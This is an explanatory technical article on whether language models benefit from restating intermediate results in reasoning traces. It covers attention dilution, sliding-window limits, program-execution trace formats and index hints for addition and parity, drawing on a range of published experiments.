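# Restating intermediate results as external working memory in long reasoning traces

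## How a transformer reads back what it has written

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a problem and giving its answer. A model that has worked out a subtotal often writes it again before the next operation, and a model that follows a program line by line may list every variable after every line, including those that did not change. One explanation for this repetition is that the trace serves as external working memory, where the model keeps intermediate results and the repeated copies make those results easier to use. A rival explanation is that the copies are a stylistic habit that does not improve the answer.

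There are three separate questions here: whether the model must write a value down at all, whether it must write the value again later, and whether the older text can then be removed. An experiment that settles one of these often leaves the others open. The *state* of a computation is the set of values needed for the rest of it, such as all current variables of a program. A *restatement* is a later copy of a value or result already in the trace.

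### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models handle text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* explains that the model outputs one word at a time, adding each word to its input before it starts on the next.

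Inside each layer, components known as attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at hand, a head computes a query vector. For every token so far, it computes a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query and a key (their dot product) gives that token a score. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output, in the definition of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. (A "value vector" belongs to the network. Plain "value" here means a number or result in the trace.)

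Writing out intermediate results is useful because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In *Show Your Work*, which introduced scratchpads for transformers, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this limit prevents the model from spending more computation on a harder problem before it produces an output. A result first computed in layer 25 is also available only to layers 26 and above, at this token and every later one, because each layer reads earlier tokens only as the layer below left them. Once the model writes the result as a token, that token becomes input to the first layer, and every layer can use it. Nye and colleagues also expected small errors to accumulate less when the model must choose a definite token at each step.

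Quanta Magazine reports proofs by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer that must answer immediately cannot solve any problem outside a certain complexity class, and that intermediate steps begin to help only when their number grows in proportion to the size of the input. This supports writing a value once. Repeating it needs a separate justification, because the first copy stays in the text, where all later tokens can attend to it.

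### Induction heads

The simplest mechanism for reading a value back is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behavior, as a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Suppose a trace contains "total 47" and, many lines later, the model writes "total" again. An attention head in an earlier layer has already copied into the vector for "47" the information that the previous token was "total". The induction head's query at the new "total" matches that information, so the head attends to "47" and makes 47 the likely next token. This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, "47" and the second "total" share no information at the start.

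Matching is harder in real traces. In "total = 47", the token before the number is "=", which also appears in every other entry, so the match has to include the variable's name. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads also do this looser matching, though their evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models is correlational. If the trace contains "total 47" in one place and "total 52" in another, both match.

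The *lookup distance* is the number of tokens between the point where a value is needed and its most recent occurrence in the trace. Because attention uses softmax, the relationship between lookup distance and difficulty is more complicated than "longer is harder".

### Dilution, and what a second copy adds

Let one token hold the value that a head needs, with a score of 8, and let the other n − 1 tokens in view score 0. The target's weight is

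e^8 / (e^8 + n − 1),

where e^8 is about 2,981. With 1,000 tokens in view the weight is about 0.75. With 30,000 it is about 0.09. The target's score has not changed; the other tokens, negligible one by one, have swelled the denominator. This is softmax dilution.

A second copy of the value, also with a score of 8, brings the combined weight of the two copies to about 0.17 at 30,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens the gain is proportionally smaller, from 0.75 to 0.86. Restoring a weight of 0.75 at 30,000 tokens would take about thirty copies with a score of 8, or a single copy with a score of 11.4, an increase equal to the natural logarithm of 30. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general rule that, under softmax, the margin by which a target's score must exceed the others to keep its weight grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. A substitute for softmax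 that gives low scores a weight of exactly zero avoids this, provided the number of high-scoring tokens stays fixed.

The formula does not include distance, so a copy adds the same weight whether it is next to the point of use or 20,000 tokens before it.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention in every softmax head of a transformer with a finite vocabulary must eventually become diluted as the number of items, n, grows. If all scores lie within a spread δ, no single weight can exceed e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as n increases. They were studying *length generalisation*, meaning correct performance on problems longer than any seen in training. They trained a small model to pick out the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention concentrated on the right item at those sizes but spread towards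 uniform as they kept doubling the number of items.

How soon this becomes a problem depends on the attention head. When Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the gap between a head's highest and lowest score averaged 5.69 and reached 14.78. A lead of 8 is therefore more than an average head would produce, but well below the 14.78 of the sharpest head. A token with that larger lead would still hold 0.99 of the weight at 30,000 tokens.

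*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution in a model of 0.6 billion parameters, trained to identify the one relevant document in a collection that fills its context. With 500 documents, or some 45,000 tokens, the relevant one supplied 0.91 of the attention output of a key layer. With 10,000 documents, around a million tokens, it supplied 0.01, and the rest came from irrelevant documents. The share of queries that the model answered correctly fell from 95.8 to 0.2 per cent; for Gemini-3-flash, with no special training, it fell from 95.0 to 16.2. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size recovered part of the loss. Lookup was nearly perfect with 500 documents, although they took up more tokens than the worked example does. A figure like 0.09 at 30,000 tokens therefore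 illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how much dilution a particular reasoning trace will show.

### When nearness matters

A nearby copy can get a higher attention score than a distant one only if the score depends on position. In most current models, this advantage could come from rotary position encoding, which rotates query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. Many researchers have assumed that scores therefore fall with distance.

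*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) showed that rotary encodings need not make attention scores fall with distance. For any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose weight peaks at exactly that distance, and for random queries and keys the expected score is the same at every distance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a small decay within a layer, but the growing influence of earlier tokens across layers works against it. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) reports that a change of position alone can reverse which of two keys scores higher for a query. In its illustration, "France" scores above "chair" for the query "country" at one distance and below it at another. A model could therefore fail to retrieve a distant value even without a steady decline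 in attention. Whether nearness helps has to be measured, and in a mathematical trace plotted in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the first and the most recent tokens took most of the weight.

Many models also have a hard cutoff. In a sliding-window layer, a token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, and anything older gets a weight of zero whatever its score. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports five such layers for every full-attention layer in all but the smallest model of the family. *Graphical einops* (2026), which takes its settings from the model files, lists a window of 1,024 tokens in 50 of the 60 layers of the largest Gemma 4, and one of 128 tokens in 18 of the 36 layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a 4,096-token window in three out of four layers.

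These models can still reach an old value through their full-attention layers. Information can also move from one window to the next as it rises through the layers. In theory it could travel one window per layer, but Muennighoff and colleagues put the practical reach closer to one and a half windows in total. Restating the value places a copy inside the current window, where every layer can attend to it directly.

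### What it costs to keep values close

Suppose a program has 5 variables and runs for 100 steps, changing one variable at each step, and each entry (say "x = 7 ;") takes 4 tokens. A *full-state trace* lists every variable after every step and keeps all earlier steps in view. It takes 5 × 4 × 100 = 2,000 tokens, and every current value is within about 20 tokens. A *changes-only trace* lists only the variable that changed. It takes 400 tokens, but a variable set at the first step and next used at the last is nearly 400 tokens back. A *state-only method* writes the full state at each step and discards the earlier steps.

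| Format | Tokens written | Most tokens in view | Longest lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-state trace | 2,000 | 2,000 | about 20 |
| Changes-only trace | 400 | 400 | nearly 400 |
| State-only method | 2,000 | about 40 | about 20 |

The changes-only trace usually does better than its longest lookup suggests. If each step changes one variable at random, the latest entry for a given variable is on average five steps back, which is again 20 tokens. Only about one lookup in ninety reaches back more than 20 steps. The full-state trace uses five times as many tokens to shorten those rare lookups. The extra tokens are worthwhile if one wrong value ruins everything after it, but wasted if the model can find the old entry anyway.

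Restating values also creates a problem, because older entries for a variable compete with the current one for attention. If x changed at the very last step, the full-state trace now holds 99 older entries for x. If all 100 entries have an attention score of 8, the current one gets a weight of 0.01. In the changes-only trace, with about 20 entries for x, it gets 0.05. Neither weight is usable unless the head can favour the latest entry. The longer full-state format has an advantage here if it always lists the variables in the same order. The latest x is then exactly 20 tokens before the place where the next x belongs, so a head that peaks at that fixed distance, which Barbero and colleagues proved possible, could pick it out without comparing versions.

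### What a restatement might do

The first possible function of a restatement is therefore to **shorten the lookup** by putting a copy of the result nearby. If it does this, the gain should be largest when the original is far back, especially when it has fallen outside the sliding windows. An extra copy placed far back can serve as a control. If it helps as much as a nearby copy, the benefit comes from added attention weight, not from nearness.

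A restatement might instead **mark which version of a value is current**. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) isolates the problem of finding the latest version in a task with a single bit of memory. The model processes a string of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read, and at each read it must output the most recently written bit. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which 80 per cent of instructions were "ignore". They then tested the models on sparse strings (98 per cent "ignore"), where the last write tends to be far back, and on dense strings (10 per cent), where it is close but follows many superseded writes. The transformers made sporadic errors on both, while an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory forward from symbol to symbol, made none in any of 100 runs. The errors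 on dense strings show that bringing a value close does not guarantee that the model reads the right version, and a trace full of outdated entries may make the choice harder.

The remaining function is to **carry the state** from step to step, so that the model can continue without the older text. Muennighoff and colleagues give the example of ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5, where only the result of the addition matters once it is done. Their method keeps the prompt and a window of the most recent tokens, 4,096 in the main experiments, and drops everything in between. Without further training, it matched full attention on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, while running three times faster. The comparison holds thinking time equal, and the windowed model writes more tokens in that time, so the result does not show that each token is as good as before. The experiment also did not track which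 values the model had copied into the window. The method bears on the third opening question because, once old text is dropped, a value outside the prompt survives only if the model has written it again or if some trace of it persists in the vectors of the remaining tokens.

An opposing view to all three is that restating is a habit. Ordinary text is repetitive. Godey and Artzi (2026) found in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a popular training corpus had already appeared within the same 4,000-token stretch. That count includes commas and words like "the", so it is little evidence about restated results, but a model trained on such text will learn to copy whether or not copying helps it reason. Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads also tend to repeat whole sequences, so a model that has listed its variables twice in a trace is more likely to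 list them again. Godey and Artzi also found that adding a dedicated copying component raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.9 to 33.1 per cent. This is weak evidence that copied results help a model reason, because the component also improved predictions of tokens that the model did not copy, and its designers credit most of the gain to better training signals.

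It is hard to tell from a reasoning trace whether a model needs the facts it restates or is only following a format. In a logic problem from *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), Qwen3-8B rewrote its whole list of known facts after every inference, following the format of the examples in its prompt. "Gary is rough" appears seven times, although only two of the inferences depend on it. Nguyen and colleagues observed an attention head copying new facts into the list, which shows how the copies got there but not whether the later steps needed them.

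A direct way to test whether a model uses its restated results is to remove or alter a copy and see whether the answer changes. Accuracy should hold if restating is only a habit, but fall if the copy shortens a lookup, marks which version of a value is current, or carries the state. The drop should be largest when lookups are long, there are many versions, or the older text is gone. A drop is still ambiguous, because a model trained on traces full of copies may do worse on a trace without them only because it is unfamiliar.

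## Program traces that write out every variable at every step

One way to avoid that ambiguity is to train a separate model on each kind of trace, so that none has to use an unfamiliar format. Computer programs suit this well because a Python interpreter can record the correct value of every variable after every line. Researchers can turn the same recording into a trace that repeats every value, one that repeats none, or a series of separate states. Each model must predict what the program returns for a given input without running it.

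### The first full-state traces

Nye and colleagues set the pattern in 2021. In their scratchpads for Python, each executed line of code alternates with a list of all local variables and their values. One of their example programs doubles a number twice. The variable v0 holds the number, and v4 counts the doublings still to come. Starting from 6, the first pass through the loop looks like this:

| Line executed | Variables listed afterwards | What changed |
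|---|---|---|
| v4 = 2 | v0: 6, v4: 2 | v4 |
| while v4 > 0 | v0: 6, v4: 2 | nothing |
| v4 -= 1 | v0: 6, v4: 1 | v4 |
| v0 *= 2 | v0: 12, v4: 1 | v0 |

Over the whole run, the trace has 18 entries for these two variables, and 12 of them repeat a value that had not changed.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a model of about 137 billion parameters on 400 small artificial programs with loops and conditions. On 200 new programs, the version that answered directly got 20 per cent right, and the version that wrote the trace first got 41.5 per cent right.

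On real programs, writing out the trace in a scratchpad at first did worse than predicting the output directly. The training set was 374 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three test inputs each, and the test set was 212 other tasks whose traces fitted into 512 tokens. Direct prediction got all three outputs right on 10.3 per cent of the tasks and the scratchpad on 5.1 per cent, a difference of about eleven tasks. The scratchpad did better when each input was counted separately, with 24.6 per cent right against 22.0 per cent. Only 6.7 per cent of the traces were correct from beginning to end, so nearly three-quarters of the scratchpad model's right outputs came after a trace with a mistake in it.

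This changed when Nye and colleagues added more training data. They had the model write some 17,000 further programs and ran them to get correct traces. The scratchpad then solved 17.3 per cent of the tasks, while direct prediction, trained on the same programs, fell to 5.1 per cent. Adding two more datasets raised the scratchpad's score to 26.6 per cent, and about nine in ten of its correct outputs then followed a trace with no errors. The gain seems to come from writing the steps while answering, not only from having seen them in training. In a test on long addition, a model first trained to write the steps got no significant benefit from that training when it had to answer without them.

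All of these comparisons are between a full trace and no trace. They are good evidence that a model with enough training should write values down, but they don't show whether the 12 repeated entries help.

### Three formats trained on the same programs

*What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, by Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a controlled test of restating. They collected about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs with a language model and with fuzzing (automatically producing semi-random inputs), and recorded more than 1.5 million executions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, separately for each format.

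Armengol-Estapé and colleagues based their full-state trace on the one used by Nye and colleagues, and took the idea for their changes-only trace from *NExT* (2024). In *NExT*, Ni and colleagues put compact traces into the prompt, as notes on the code, to help a model repair bugs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues instead had the model write the compact trace itself.

In the state-only method, called a dynamic scratchpad, the prompt contains the program and one state. The model writes the state after the next line runs, that state goes into a new prompt, and this repeats until the function returns.

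The full-state and changes-only formats can be compared directly. They differ in whether they repeat unchanged values, but both keep every earlier step in view, and both models trained on whole traces of the same programs and had a window of 8,192 tokens. The state-only method differs from them in several ways at once, so its results need more careful interpretation.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested all three on CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short functions, where a run took about 11 lines, and on the MBPP functions that contain nested loops, where a run took about 74 lines. For longer runs, they used three simple algorithms. The first counts the steps the Collatz rule (halve an even number, replace an odd n with 3n + 1) takes to reach 1. The second advances a four-bit binary counter n times, and the third computes Fibonacci numbers.

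| Test | Direct answer | Full-state | Changes-only | State-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CruxEval | 49.3% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 73.3% |
| MBPP, nested loops | 47.3% | 64.5% | 77.4% | 73.1% |
| Collatz | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Binary counter | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Fibonacci | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The full-state trace did not beat the changes-only trace on any of the five tests. The two are level on CruxEval, where the one-point gap is eight functions out of 800 and could easily be chance. A tie there is roughly what one would expect if restating works by shortening lookups, because every value in an 11-line run is already close by.

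On the nested loops, the full-state model did clearly worse than the changes-only model. The percentages fit a set of 93 functions, with the full-state model solving 60 and the changes-only model solving 72. The solved functions took an average of 58 lines for the full-state model and 74 for the changes-only model. If the changes-only model solved the same 60 functions plus another twelve, those twelve averaged about 150 lines. So repeating the values did not help on the longer runs, where it could have helped most.

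The changes-only model also managed some very long lookups. It correctly stopped the binary counter after 103 rounds, which required comparing the round number with n at the top of every round. The run takes 479 lines, and the trace lists n only once, at the start. By the end, both that copy and the one in the prompt's function call were thousands of tokens back.

Restating the state helped in one arrangement, on long runs where the restated state replaced the history. The state-only model completed one run of the binary counter by getting 14,055 states right in a row. A model that made an error once in 10,000 steps would complete a run of that length only about a quarter of the time.

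A second comparison of formats, in *SemCoder* (2024), gave mixed results. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model on the same programs in several formats. The full-state scratchpad scored lower than a more concise trace on CruxEval (50.6 per cent against 55.6) but higher on the execution problems of LiveCodeBench (39.9 against 35.9). A running commentary in plain English, which mentioned only the important values and changes, beat both, with 63.5 per cent on CruxEval and 58.5 on LiveCodeBench. Ding and colleagues attribute the state traces' lower scores to redundant values. That may be part of the reason, but the commentary also explained why each change happened, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of brevity.

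### What the earlier steps contribute

In practice, the list of local variables leaves out part of the program's state, so earlier steps can still matter, and the state-only method has to make up for what is missing.

In a loop through the letters a, b, a, for example, the variables alone do not show whether the current "a" belongs to the first pass or the last. A model that sees the whole trace can count the passes it has already written. This is impossible when the old text is dropped and the model sees only one state, so Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added a count of the passes to every state, which the other formats did not need.

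Many CruxEval functions step through a string one character at a time. This is hard for language models because a token often covers several characters and token boundaries are irregular. A model with the earlier steps in its context can continue from the last character it handled, but if it has only the current state, it has to count from the beginning of the string on every pass. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute most of the five-point gap between full-state and state-only on CruxEval to this recounting, a problem they did not fix.

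In both cases the history served as a record of progress. The state could include such a record, as the loop count shows, but the designer has to notice that it is needed. The answer to the third opening question, whether the older text can be deleted, therefore depends on how well the designer chooses what to include in the state.

### Why the full-state traces failed on long runs

The full-state traces may have reached the length limit in the long runs, so those runs don't prove that old copies of the variables interfere with later steps.

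The full-state model succeeded on all twelve runs of up to 88 lines, four for each algorithm, and failed on every longer one. The shortest run it failed had 353 lines, so it starts to fail somewhere between 88 and 353 lines.

The 8,192-token window alone could explain this. The Collatz run from 103 has 353 lines, which leaves 23 tokens per line for the code, the variables and the labels around them. The Fibonacci run has 414 lines, which leaves 20 tokens per line, and the binary counter has 479, which leaves 17. The binary counter has six variables and the Fibonacci program five, some with values of over 20 digits, so those two traces almost certainly overflowed. Collatz has only two variables, so 23 tokens per line may or may not have been enough.

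The changes-only model fits the same explanation. Its longest success was the run of 479 lines, and its closest failure in length was the Collatz run from 457, at about 515 lines. Harder arithmetic is unlikely to have caused that failure, because after 41 steps the sequence from 457 reaches 103 and then goes through exactly the numbers the model had already traced correctly.

The state-only method never comes near the limit, because each prompt holds a single state. Length does not seem to explain its two failures either. It got the 587-line Collatz run from 2,620 wrong but the 619-line run from 3,038 right. With the binary counter, it again failed at 2,620 and succeeded at 3,038, although the longer run includes every round of the shorter one.

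The two models also differ in training. The state-only model was trained on single steps, so its input at step 14,000 is much like its input at step 1. The full-state model has to write its four-hundredth state at the end of a very long text, and its training data may have included few texts that long.

The state-only model got 96.3 per cent of individual states fully correct and the full-state model 86.4 per cent, but these figures probably measure different things, so they may not favour dropping the history. At 96.3 per cent per step, a run of 8.3 lines (the state-only model's average on CruxEval) would succeed 73 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly that model's score. At 86.4 per cent per step, the full-state model would finish only about one run in five correctly, yet it got 78.7 per cent of the answers right. Its wrong states must be concentrated in a few traces, presumably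 because one error spoils the states after it. Each test of the state-only model started from a correct state, so earlier errors could not carry over.

So the long runs are good evidence that a model can do without the older text once the state is complete, but weak evidence that the older text does harm. The comparison does not include a full-state model with a larger window, which would help show whether it does.

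### How often the state has to appear

A model could also save tokens by writing the state less often. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a version of the state-only model to predict up to ten lines ahead and let it take the jump it was most confident about. On CruxEval it needed 2.9 steps instead of 8.3, but its accuracy fell from 73.3 to 60.8 per cent. On Collatz it matched the step-by-step model with 39 per cent of the steps. On the binary counter it solved one input out of nine.

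In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on Python sessions of 64 commands that shuffled the values of five variables. Print statements revealed part of the state every one to four commands. They never printed the full state, because a model could then ignore everything before it. As the prints moved further apart, the model's accuracy fell quickly. When each command could rearrange all five variables instead of only swapping two, the model did not learn the task from sparse prints. A DeltaNet, a recurrent network that carries a memory forward from token to token, did learn it and stayed accurate on longer sessions. The need for frequent written states thus seems to come from the transformer more than from the task.

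Training can somewhat reduce the need to write out every variable at every step. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Code World Model to skip ahead in a program the way a programmer does with a debugger. Before this training, the model scored 58.1 per cent on CruxEval when it had to predict the return value in one step. Afterwards it scored 77.9 per cent, or 83.2 per cent if the prompt also contained the line where the function returns. Accuracy still fell as the jumps skipped more states, and the original model scored 87.7 per cent when it wrote out the whole trace.

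### What later models write

The Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on traces from more than 120 million Python functions. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the trace format, which lists the names of all the variables after each line but gives only the values that have changed, with two dots in place of the rest. This saves space mainly when the unchanged values are long strings or lists, since two dots take up about as much room as a small number.

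Restated text makes up much of the trace. On CruxEval, an average step used 11.7 tokens for the variables and 11.2 for the line of code, which the model copies from the program in its prompt. A whole trace averaged 497 tokens. When the same model reasoned freely in English, it used 1,164 tokens and was right more often (94.3 against 87.7 per cent). But how well a format works depends a good deal on how much the model has practised it. Before reinforcement learning, in which the model practised free reasoning on problems with checkable answers, it was right more often with the trace (87.3 per cent) than in English (83.3 per cent).

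Beck and colleagues kept the two dots for unchanged variables because few variables change from one line to the next, some Python objects are very large, and the sequences have to stay manageable. Their model writes out every variable again only after it enters or leaves a function or jumps to a chosen line. At these points, "unchanged since the last step" is no longer useful, because a new function has a different set of variables, and after a jump many lines have run without being recorded. They do not report a version without these full listings, so the listings' contribution to accuracy is unknown.

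Traces can still run too long when they leave out unchanged values. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) ran the Code World Model on programs from HumanEval, a set of coding problems, with a budget of 8,000 tokens. The model gave a wrong answer on 4.5 per cent of them and ran out of tokens on another 4.1 per cent. On CruxEval, where few traces ran out, most of the wrong answers involved strings. Some errors came from values that the trace never contained, such as the inner result of a nested expression. When Rahmani rewrote the failing programs to put more of these intermediate results on their own lines, the CruxEval score rose from 85.0 to 90.4 per cent. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, but it suggests that leaving out a value the trace has never recorded does more harm than leaving out a repeat of one it has.

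Rahmani also tested longer runs, using programs that shuffle five variables up to 128 times. A shuffle can change every variable, so the model has to write out most of the state at each step, and all the outdated states remain in view. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because it wrote the wrong next line of the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still had the right final state 90 per cent of the time after 128 steps, or roughly one wrong state in 1,200. The outdated states evidently did little harm at this length. The model lacked a reliable way to keep its place in the program. The trace puts the current values right next to where they are used, but it has no line numbers, and the next instruction is one of up to 128 lines that look almost the same.

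## Labels copied from the question into the answer: addition and parity

The Code World Model lost track of its position among program lines that looked almost alike. Small transformers have the same trouble with the simpler task of adding two long numbers, because the digits don't show which column they belong to. One remedy is to put a label, known as an *index hint*, before every digit in the question and train the model to copy the labels into its answer. The labels have no arithmetic content, so copying them differs from restating a variable's value. The experiments date from 2023 to 2025 and used small transformers trained from scratch on a single task, most with roughly 25 to 110 million parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about large pretrained models.

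### Why short sums do not teach long ones

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, split each step of an addition into two parts. The model first finds the two digits that belong together, then adds them and the carry from the previous column. Short sums cover all 200 cases of the adding (ten options for each digit, with or without a carry), but finding the digits depends on how long the numbers are.

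In 54+37=91, with one token per digit, the 9 is six tokens after the 5 and three tokens after the 3. If both numbers and the answer have n digits, the matching digits are 2n + 2 and n + 1 tokens back. Those distances are 82 and 41 tokens for 40-digit numbers, and 102 and 51 for 50-digit numbers. A model trained on sums of up to 40 digits has never had to match digits 102 or 51 tokens apart.

The mistakes fit this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11-digit sums, the models often added the digits next to the correct ones. Placing each matching pair side by side in the question did not help, because the errors moved to neighbouring positions in the answer. So a short lookup distance is not enough if the model still has to count positions exactly.

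### How a label replaces counting

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, a paper from Apple, introduced index hints with the example a5b4+a3b7>b1a9. The question is 54 + 37, with ">" in place of the equals sign. The answer is in reverse, units first, so b1a9 stands for 91. A model can produce it in four steps:

| Text so far | What the model needs to find | Next token |
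|---|---|---|
| a5b4+a3b7> | the last label in the question | b |
| a5b4+a3b7>b | the digits after the earlier b's: 4 + 7 = 11 | 1 |
| a5b4+a3b7>b1 | the label that comes before b | a |
| a5b4+a3b7>b1a | the digits after the earlier a's, and the carry: 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 | 9 |

Induction heads can do the second and fourth steps, and the number of digits in between does not affect the match. During training, the labels start at a random point in a fixed sequence, so the model is trained on all of them and longer sums introduce no unfamiliar labels.

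The trace never contains the carry, because the model can work it out from the previous column. A pair of digits that sums to 10 or more always produces a carry, and a pair that sums to 8 or less never does. If the pair sums to exactly 9, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came in and another goes out. The answer therefore also records the state of the computation.

### A theory of which formats help

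The hints came from a broader attempt to predict when a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on long ones. Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A RASP-L program has no loops or branches. It can compare two positions in the text or step from one to the next, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving the length of the question to find its middle. The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

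The models generalised to longer inputs on four tasks with short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string without repeated symbols. The team could not write a short program for plain addition, parity, or copying strings with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, the models did no better than chance once the input was five or more tokens longer than any in training.

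There is no practical way to find the shortest program for a task, so a model's failure can always be explained by supposing that no short program exists. The conjecture is more convincing where Zhou and colleagues changed a task's format to make its program shorter or longer and the models' performance changed in the predicted direction. These changes included adding index hints and reversing the answer.

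With hints in place, models trained on shorter sums could add two random 50-digit numbers whether they wrote the leading digit or the units first. But random sums are easier because a carry seldom travels far, whereas in 381 + 619 = 1000 it runs through every column. On 50-digit sums with long carries like this, most of the models that wrote the units first were perfect once they had trained on sums of more than 40 digits, while the models that wrote the leading digit first did not generalise at all. Writing the leading digit first is harder because the model has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes any of the answer. Models using this order did generalise, however, when their training sums contained carry chains of every length.

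### Parity with a running sign

Parity is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The answer is a single symbol, so unlike the answer to an addition problem, it contains no record of the earlier steps. A model that works through the string has to write that record separately.

In Zhou and colleagues' format, the string 00110 becomes a0b0c1d1e0>, and the model writes + c − d +. A plus means the number of 1s so far is even, and a minus means it is odd. The model starts with a plus, then copies the label of each 1 and flips the sign after it. The last sign is the answer. Each step requires only the latest label, the latest sign and the next 1 in the question.

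Some models trained on strings of up to 30 symbols were perfect on strings of 50, as were all the models trained on strings of up to 40. The team believed this was the first strong length generalisation on parity by a transformer trained from scratch.

In a second scratchpad format, the model wrote the last digit of the total number of 1s and then the parity. This format is shorter and more intuitive, but the model has to count the 1s in the whole string before it writes the first token. It learned this format more slowly, and no run generalised significantly to strings of length 50. An intermediate result is useful only if the model can compute it reliably from the text already in its context.

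### A scratchpad that made things worse

The task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string shows how much an unsuitable intermediate step can harm performance. For example, the answer for "a b b c b a c b" is b. Models that answered directly did well on this task. Even those trained on strings of at most 10 symbols had a median accuracy of 50 per cent on strings of 60 symbols, compared with 20 per cent for guessing at random among the five distinct symbols in a string.

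Zhou and colleagues then added a scratchpad that looks natural to a person but requires a longer RASP-L program than the original task. On strings of 50 symbols, the models did much worse with it than without it. They made more mistakes, both in the scratchpad as a whole and in the final answer, and learned more slowly. A second version took the symbols in order of appearance, so the model did not have to sort them. It also did much worse than answering directly. A transformer can compare the counts of all the symbols in parallel, so the written steps replaced an easy computation with a harder one.

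Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, had already found that a scratchpad helped on addition but not on sorting, parity or the other small reasoning tasks they tested. They trained models of 107 million parameters, and the result held for every scratchpad format and every method of encoding positions they tried. They varied the format by including different combinations of five parts in each step: the digits or symbols it starts from, the computation, the result, any updated variables (such as the carry), and the input still to be processed.

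The two teams' results seem to conflict on parity. The labels may explain the difference, but so may the length of the training problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues limited their scratchpad problems to a length of 8 to save memory, while Zhou's team had trained on strings of up to 40.

The remaining input is a restatement in the strict sense. After adding the last digits of 53726 and 1917, the model writes that "5 3 7 2 + 1 9 1" remains. Kazemnejad and colleagues called this redundant, because attention can reach the same digits in the question. The copy could still make the digits easier to find, because the next pair is always at the ends of the two shortened numbers, so the model does not have to count columns. But keeping track of position this way takes a lot of text. In a sum of two 100-digit numbers, the copies would contain 9,900 digits, whereas index hints would need only about 300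 labels.

To see which text the models relied on, the team measured how far back the models attended. In the two best-performing designs, attention went mostly to tokens that were nearby or far away, which suggests that the models used both the current step and the original question. But the measurement averages over all heads and layers, so it does not show which copy of the digits the models used for the sum.

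### From 40 digits to 100

The best result with index hints came in February 2024 from Zhou and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained models of 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. They also reversed the digits of each number and used FIRE, a flexible position encoding that learns how much to adjust each attention score for distance. During training they spaced the position numbers out at random, so that training would cover the large position numbers that occur in longer sums. The best of ten models got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums completely right. If its errors were independent, that would be about one wrong digit in 5,000.

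Without hints, none of the four position encodings tested generalised to longer sums, even in the best of ten runs. Models with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, a length they had trained on. Both had done reasonably well without hints when the training sums had at most 10 digits. The hints therefore helped the models learn the task as well as generalise to longer sums.

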